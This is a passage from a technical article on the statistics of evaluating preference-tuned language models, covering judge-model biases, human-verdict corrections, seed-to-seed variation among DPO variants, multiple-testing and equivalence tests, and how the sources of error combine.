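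The verdicts for one wording form a comparison graph, in which an arrow from A to B means the judge preferred A's answer. The researchers counted the cycles of three or four models in each graph and found that graphs with more cycles tended to produce rankings further from Chatbot Arena's. In each category of ten questions, they therefore kept the 25 graphs with the fewest cycles out of 50. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to samples of 20 of these graphs, counting ties as half-wins.

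The table gives the average distance from Arena's ranking over eight categories, on a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse.

| Verdicts used | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| All five wordings | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Wordings with the fewest cycles | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Fewest cycles, at most two wordings per question | 0.070 | 0.076 |
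| Fewest cycles, one wording per question | 0.072 | 0.086 |

Paraphrases alone helped only slightly, and filtering out cycles helped more. But filtering also changes which questions count, since the 25 graphs could come from as few as five of the ten questions. When Huang, Sun and Yang limited the number of wordings per question, the advantage over using all the wordings disappeared with GPT-5 and shrank or reversed with M-Prometheus. Much of the improvement may therefore come from dropping whole questions, which would be hard to justify if users ask questions like those.

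The kind of question mattered more than the wording. With GPT-5 as the judge and the original wording, the distance from Arena's ranking was 0.039 for maths and 0.168 for writing. Filtering also increased the distance in some categories. For humanities questions, it was 0.061 with filtering and 0.044 with all the wordings.

The confidence intervals are mostly within 0.002 of the filtered results, but they come from repeatedly drawing 20 of the same 25 graphs, so they don't measure how the results would change with ten new questions. Paraphrases of one question are also clustered, like repeated votes on one MT-Bench question, so they can't replace a larger set of questions.

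### When the judge contradicts itself

AlpacaEval shows each pair of answers to the judge once, in random order. Suppose the judge gives model A a win probability of 0.8 when its answer comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The random order makes the average correct, at 0.65, but the score on any one prompt is 0.15 too high or too low. Over 805 prompts, these errors would contribute about half a point to the standard error.

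Judging each pair in both orders and averaging removes that noise but takes twice as many judgments. An evaluator comparing two trained models could also use the same random order for both on each prompt, so that much of the noise cancels in the paired difference.

If the judge gives a plain verdict, reversing the order of the two answers can lead to a contradiction, which researchers resolve in different ways. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* records a tie in its standard method. With M-Prometheus, Huang, Sun and Yang asked the judge to score the answers separately and chose the one with the higher score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) dropped contradictory pairs from its training data.

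The way contradictory verdicts are scored can change which model wins. Suppose a judge prefers A in both orders on 45 of 100 pairs, prefers B in both on 35, and contradicts itself on 20. A's win rate is 55 per cent if contradictions count as half-wins and 56 per cent if they are excluded. If each order is scored separately, A's win rate in either order could be anything from 45 to 65 per cent.

Checking both orders doesn't remove the judge's other biases, but replacing the judge can show how large they might be. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on five models. All three ranked the models the same way, but the win rate of one version of GPT-4 ranged from 20.5 to 34.3 per cent. On Arena-Hard, according to *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, changing the judge moved Gemini 2.5 from second place with 79.0 per cent to eighth with 49.1 per cent. The published margins of error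 were 2 and 2.5 points.

### Correcting the judge with human verdicts

A small human sample can correct the average error of a judge. The method is known as prediction-powered inference, and its simplest form is

corrected rate = J + (Hₙ − Jₙ)

J is the judge's win rate on all the prompts. Hₙ and Jₙ are the human and judge win rates on the n prompts that people also judged. Suppose the judge gives a model 37 per cent on all 805 prompts. If, on a random 100 of those prompts, the judge gives it 39 per cent and people give it 33 per cent, the corrected rate is 31 per cent.

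The precision of the corrected rate depends on how often the judge and the person disagree. With 100 human verdicts and win rates near 37 per cent, its standard error is about 3.4 points if they disagree on 10 per cent of prompts, 4.5 points at 20 per cent and 5.4 points at 30 per cent. Using the 100 human verdicts alone gives 4.8 points. In the DPO summarisation test, GPT-4 and the volunteers disagreed roughly 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, this simple correction would be less precise than using the human verdicts alone. Giving the judge's verdicts a lower weight can avoid this loss of precision, but then they contribute little.

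The correction works only if people rate a random sample of the prompts. If they rate only the pairs on which the judge seemed unsure, the correction will usually be wrong. It also treats the human verdict as the truth, so any bias in the selection of raters will affect the corrected result. An evaluator comparing two models needs human verdicts on both, because a judge may overrate one model's answers and not the other's.

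### Predicting a human rating without new human verdicts

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* proposes a method that needs human votes on older models but none on the new one. A judge scores both answers from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factuality and clarity, in both orders. The average difference, s, then becomes a probability:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

The researchers estimate β from human votes on other models, leaving out ties. With β at 0.5, a one-point difference means a 62 per cent chance that people prefer A, and a four-point difference means an 88 per cent chance. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model to these probabilities, a method they call Soft-Elo.

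Counting only wins and losses gives narrow preferences the same weight as decisive ones, which makes strong models look too strong and weak ones too weak. In a test of eight judges on 55 models from Chatbot Arena, ratings based on wins and losses differed from the human ratings by an average of 45.9 Elo points. Soft-Elo reduced the average error to 17.9 points but hardly changed the order of the models.

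To turn the remaining error into an interval, they used split conformal prediction, which measures how wrong the method was on models whose human ratings are known:

1. For each of 27 known models, divide the error in its rating by the standard error from a bootstrap.
2. Put the 27 results in order and take the 26th smallest.
3. Multiply that number by the new model's standard error, and extend the interval that far on either side of its rating.

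The interval will contain the new model's human rating at least 90 per cent of the time if the new model is exchangeable with the 27, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. That assumption fails if, for instance, the judge is biased towards a new family of models or the prompts change. The guarantee is also an average over models, so coverage could be poor for the strongest ones. The interval predicts a model's rating on Arena, which reflects any biases Arena's voters have.

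These intervals were typically between 132 and 261 Elo points wide, depending on the judge, and Soft-Elo narrowed them to between 74 and 143. Even the narrowest extends about 37 points either side of the estimate, while the gap between win rates of 37.0 and 36.5 per cent against a common baseline is less than 4 Elo points.

### AlpacaEval in late 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval 2, but often with another judge and alongside other tests. In February 2026, Viano, Zhou and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, reported win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and GPT-4 as the opponent. Those rates aren't comparable with the ones in *SimPO*, although both papers use the name AlpacaEval. The error bars on Viano and colleagues' summary chart are also different, because they show the spread between three different starting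 models. Researchers also use AlpacaEval 3 and MT-Bench.

A fixed opponent becomes less useful as models improve. With 805 prompts, the standard error is about 12 Elo points at a win rate of 50 per cent and about 28 points at 95 per cent, where few prompts are left on which a better model could gain. In 2024, Meng and colleagues' best model, with 9 billion parameters, already had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo, but it ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, where people voted.

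Some researchers now build their own arenas, where they compare many models in pairs and compute Elo ratings from a judge's verdicts. Raychev and colleagues did this for creative writing in October 2026. They trained language models with DPO on preferences from two kinds of judge, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that wrote out its reasoning first. A third, larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, then compared the stories these models wrote.

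According to the larger judge, the immediate verdicts produced the better writer in seven of eight settings, and the bootstrap interval for the lead excluded zero in five. Raychev and colleagues state that these intervals do not account for the clustering of verdicts by prompt or for variation between fresh answers and between training runs.

They also asked a different judge to compare the best models from two of the settings. The original leads of 135 and 269 Elo points imply about 60 wins in 80 comparisons. With the new judge, the count was 42, or 52.5 per cent, with an interval from 41.7 to 63.1. The researchers call this inconclusive about which kind of judge trains the better writer. But it suggests that the original leads were too large, partly because the researchers had picked each model at the point where the first judge rated it highest.

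## Repeated training runs: do variants of DPO differ at all

A claim that one training method beats another needs an uncertainty interval that covers the variation between training runs. Repeating a run with the same data and settings but a new random seed produces a different model with a different score. The seed is a number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

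Scores can vary widely between training runs of the same recipe. *Projected Distillation* (2026), which trains models on lightly corrected versions of their own wrong answers, reports three such runs that scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 per cent on a set of competition maths problems. Drawing fresh answers from a single trained model typically changed its score by only about 0.6 points. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning gave a small Llama model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

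Published error bars often leave out variation between training runs. Viano and colleagues calculated theirs by treating each prompt as an independent sample, which they describe as standard for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. *AlphaPO* (2025), which proposes another DPO variant, reports results for the "best run" of each method, with a standard deviation over prompts but not over runs.

### A hundred runs of 20 variants

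In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li trained Qwen 2.5 models with many methods in one codebase, so that the runs differed as little as possible apart from the training objective. The largest experiment compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. Among the alternatives, IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and SimPO drops the frozen copy of the starting model that DPO uses as a reference. Li used default settings and did not tune each variant.

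The scores are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with known answers, so they involve no raters, pairwise comparisons or ties. The table shows six of the alternatives, with intervals calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Variant | Mean accuracy | SD between runs | Lead over DPO | 95% interval for the lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.013 |
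| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.8 to 6.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | −0.2 to 5.4 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.9% | 2.4 | +0.1 | −3.3 to 3.5 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | −14.4 to −1.8 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 | below 0.0001 |

Tested individually, ORPO and DPOP both beat DPO at the 5 per cent level, but Li ran 19 tests. If no variant differed from DPO, we would expect about one of the 19 to be significant by chance. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent.

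The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 per cent even when the tests are related, as they are here because they all use the same five DPO runs. Equivalently, each p-value can be multiplied by 19, which gives 0.25 for ORPO and 0.36 for DPOP, so neither is significant. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it does worse.

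Whether the ORPO result is significant therefore depends on how many other variants Li tested. A paper that compared DPO with ORPO alone, or a paper with three variants, could have reported the same ten runs as a significant win. New variants are usually published in separate papers, and nobody corrects for the tests in the others.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Li concludes that changing the loss function yields negligible gains, but five seeds are too few to establish that. If both methods have DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, five runs of each give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 4.6 points, or about 7.8 points after the correction. The paper puts the detectable difference at 1 point, which is inconsistent with its own standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take about 80 runs of each method, even without the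 correction.

A software bug makes the spread uncertain. Li found that the component that orders the training data had ignored the seed, and that 12 of the 20 variants ended every run with exactly the same loss. It is unclear why their accuracies still varied. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods three times each, and DPO's standard deviation fell to 0.7 points.

IPO beat DPO on all three new seeds, by 3.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. In a paired analysis, the average lead is 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.01, which remains significant after correction for the four comparisons with DPO in that experiment. In the larger experiment, IPO led by 2.6 points. Together, the two sets of runs suggest that IPO has a small, real advantage on this task, although the main result was that no variant significantly beat DPO.

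An evaluator who wants to claim that two methods are practically equal needs an equivalence test. It extends the non-inferiority test to both sides:

1. Choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, such as 2 points.
2. Test whether the true difference is above −2, and separately whether it is below +2, each at the 5 per cent level.
3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, which happens when the whole 90 per cent interval lies between −2 and +2.

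Hinge's average is almost identical to DPO's, and the 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 2.9 points, so Hinge passes with a margin of 3 points but not 2. No other variant passes at 3. DPO's own runs vary so much that no variant in the table could have passed at 2 points, even with the same average as DPO. If two methods are equal and both have a standard deviation of 2.3, showing this with 80 per cent probability requires about 23 runs of each for a margin of 2 points and about 90 for a margin of 1.

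### Orders that change with model size and marking

Li also compared methods at four model sizes, and their ranking at 1.5 billion parameters was almost the reverse of their ranking at 7 billion. The table includes KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Strict marking accepts an answer only in the requested format, while flexible marking accepts the correct number anywhere in the answer.

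| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict marking, nine of the ten pairs of methods reverse order between the two model sizes, and SimPO goes from last to first. Under flexible marking, DPO ranks first at 7B and SimPO ranks fourth. Supervised fine-tuning falls from first to last under both kinds of marking.

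The 7B figures come from before Li fixed the bug. Several methods have a reported standard deviation of 0.0 because the same run was repeated, so each of those figures reflects only one distinct run. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points, but two DPO runs at 3B differed by 4.1 points, scoring 16.5 and 12.4 per cent. KTO's only run at 3B scored 15.3 per cent, so whether it looks better than DPO depends on the seed.

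The statistical reasoning in this study carries over to pairwise evaluation, but the effect sizes and the order of the methods don't. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at maths problems, and much of the score depended on formatting. Even on another maths test, five methods that spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K finished within 0.54 points of one another.

Tuned variants look different when a judge model compares them. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least 24 combinations of settings for each of eight methods and compared the best models. On Arena-Hard with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO scored 21.5 per cent, ORPO 20.9, IPO 19.1 and DPO 19.0. The margins of error are about 2 points and account only for the choice of prompts. SimPO's very poor result at 1.5 billion parameters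 is therefore weak evidence of how a tuned SimPO would do in a pairwise comparison.

### Online DPO with three seeds

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether online DPO works better with informative pairs of answers than with pairs chosen at random. In online DPO, the model writes new answers during training and a judge model labels pairs of them. They trained three runs per setting and measured win rates against the model before DPO, using the same judge that labelled the training pairs.

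With GPT-5 as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, random choice had a win rate of 54.7 per cent and active selection had 49.0 per cent. The standard deviations were only 0.1 and 0.9 points, so three runs are enough to tell the two apart here. The interval for the 5.7-point gap is about 3.5 to 7.9 points.

The gap depends heavily on the judge. These are win rates for a smaller Qwen model trained to be harmless, with standard deviations over three seeds.

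| Judge | Random pairs | Actively selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 60.2% ± 4.9 | 60.5% ± 6.0 |
| Skywork | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
| DeBERTa | 97.9% ± 1.3 | 96.7% ± 1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |

Random choice leads by 19 points with GPT-5-mini as the judge and is roughly level with the other three judges. Changing the judge also changes the training labels, so the table can't show whether the results differ because the judges score differently or because their labels produce different models.

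Some runs failed outright. For a Llama model with DeBERTa as the judge, random choice averaged 73.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, while active selection averaged 96.5 per cent. Two runs near 96 per cent and one near 29 would produce the figures for random choice. Someone with a single run of each method would probably have reported either that the two were nearly equal or that active selection was far better.

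Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may protect fragile models from such collapses. Three runs are weak evidence for that, because a method that collapses in a third of its runs still has a 30 per cent chance of completing three without a collapse. On another dataset, with the same Llama model and judge, active selection was the unstable method. A collapsed model can also have a high win rate. One model trained with Beaver ended up giving empty answers to all 16 sampled prompts while winning more than 70 per cent of its comparisons.

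### Other repeated comparisons

Win rates vary much less in other studies. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, tested whether a well-chosen third of a preference dataset could replace the whole. Over three seeds, the standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.9 points on AlpacaEval and 0.5 to 2.8 on MT-Bench. Training on the full dataset gave a score of 18.0 per cent on AlpacaEval, and training on the chosen third gave 16.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

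In the paper's most striking result, a SimPO model trained on the selected third of the data scored 25.2 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for one trained on the full dataset. Lee and colleagues describe their repeated runs as SimPO runs, but the scores match their DPO results, so the 25.2 per cent seems to come from a single run.

*CARE* (2026), a paper on training models against evolving scoring rubrics, reports that three new runs each won 45.0 per cent of 300 comparisons with GPT-4.1's answers, while the original run won 47 per cent. The margin of error with 300 prompts is 5.6 points, so in this test the choice of prompts adds more uncertainty than the choice of seed.

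### Adding up the sources of error

If the sources of error are independent, their variances add up. For a direct comparison of two methods,

Var(win rate) = runs/s + prompts/P + raters/R + votes/N

Here, s is the number of training runs per method, P the number of prompts, R the number of raters and N the number of votes. Each numerator is a variance in squared percentage points.

Suppose the true win rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between pairs of runs, which gives a variance of 4. When the win rate is near 50 per cent, a single vote has a variance of about 2,500. With the correlations used earlier for HUMAINE, 0.3 between votes on the same prompt and 0.05 between votes by the same person, that splits into 750 for prompts, 125 for raters and 1,625 for individual votes.

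| Design | Runs | Prompts | Raters | Votes | Total | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run per method, 800 prompts, 100 raters, 800 votes | 4.0 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 2.03 | 8.22 | 5.6 points |
| The same, with 8,000 votes | 4.0 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 6.39 | 5.0 points |
| Ten times the prompts, raters and votes | 4.0 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 4.42 | 4.1 points |
| 5 runs per method, 800 votes shared among them | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 2.03 | 5.02 | 4.4 points |

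More votes can't reduce the first term. Even with unlimited prompts, raters and votes, one run of each method leaves a margin of 3.9 points. Five runs with the original 800 votes give a smaller margin than one run with 8,000 votes from the same people on the same prompts. An evaluator who used the third design but ignored variation between training runs would report a margin of 1.3 points instead of 4.1.

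The table assumes that the evaluator knows how much runs vary. An evaluator who estimates this from five runs needs a wider interval, and it can't be estimated from one run. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found the same pattern in image models. Retraining changed a standard quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model, and generating ten times as many images from each model did not change the spread between runs.

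### When retraining costs too much

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) gives the usual reason for using one seed, that fine-tuning large models is expensive. This reason is weak for small models, since Li's whole study of about 240 runs cost roughly $705 in computing time. Expense is a serious problem for the largest models, and a small model is a poor substitute if the ranking of methods changes with size.

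Repeating only the baseline takes less compute. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) called the resulting spread the "noise floor" and found it was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted for the test. With five baseline runs and one run of a new method, the new method's lead is significant only if it exceeds about three standard deviations, assuming both methods vary equally. That is 6.9 points if the standard deviation is 2.3.

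Researchers who train each method three times can pair the runs by seed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a study of captions for human movement, does this for DPO and a variant, and calculates the confidence interval from the three differences. With so few differences, the standard error is multiplied by 4.30 instead of 1.96, so only gains that are large or very consistent across seeds will be significant. Three seeds were enough in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), where the variant beat DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points in accuracy with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5.

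Some of the evidence already exists. Developers who train several seeds and keep the best could publish the scores of the rest. Researchers can also use the runs from their search for good settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best configurations to check that no result depended on one lucky run. Those averages mix the effects of settings and seeds, so they can't replace repeated runs with the same settings.

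They also compared families of methods. Four of their eight methods train on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and four push each answer's score up or down separately. At 8B, all four gap-based methods scored higher on Arena-Hard than the other four. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and only one puts the best four in the gap-based group, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This is evidence that the families differ at 8B, though the 3B results were mixed. The test can't show whether DPO differs from SimPO.

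In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) compared many versions of the RLHF objective and found none that was best throughout. How well training had minimised the loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did, so they recommend training with several seeds. In RLHF, the training loss can therefore help identify poor runs with no extra evaluation. They warn against using DPO's loss this way, because it can improve while the win rate falls.

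If there is money for only a few more runs, they are best used to retrain the apparent winner and the baseline on new seeds. Choosing a method because it scored highest inflates its score, as happens when developers pick the best of many private Arena entries. *The Predictive--Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), a study of an agent that plays a card game, selected a training variant that had beaten the baseline on three of five seeds and had a higher average. On five new seeds, the variant lost to the baseline every time.
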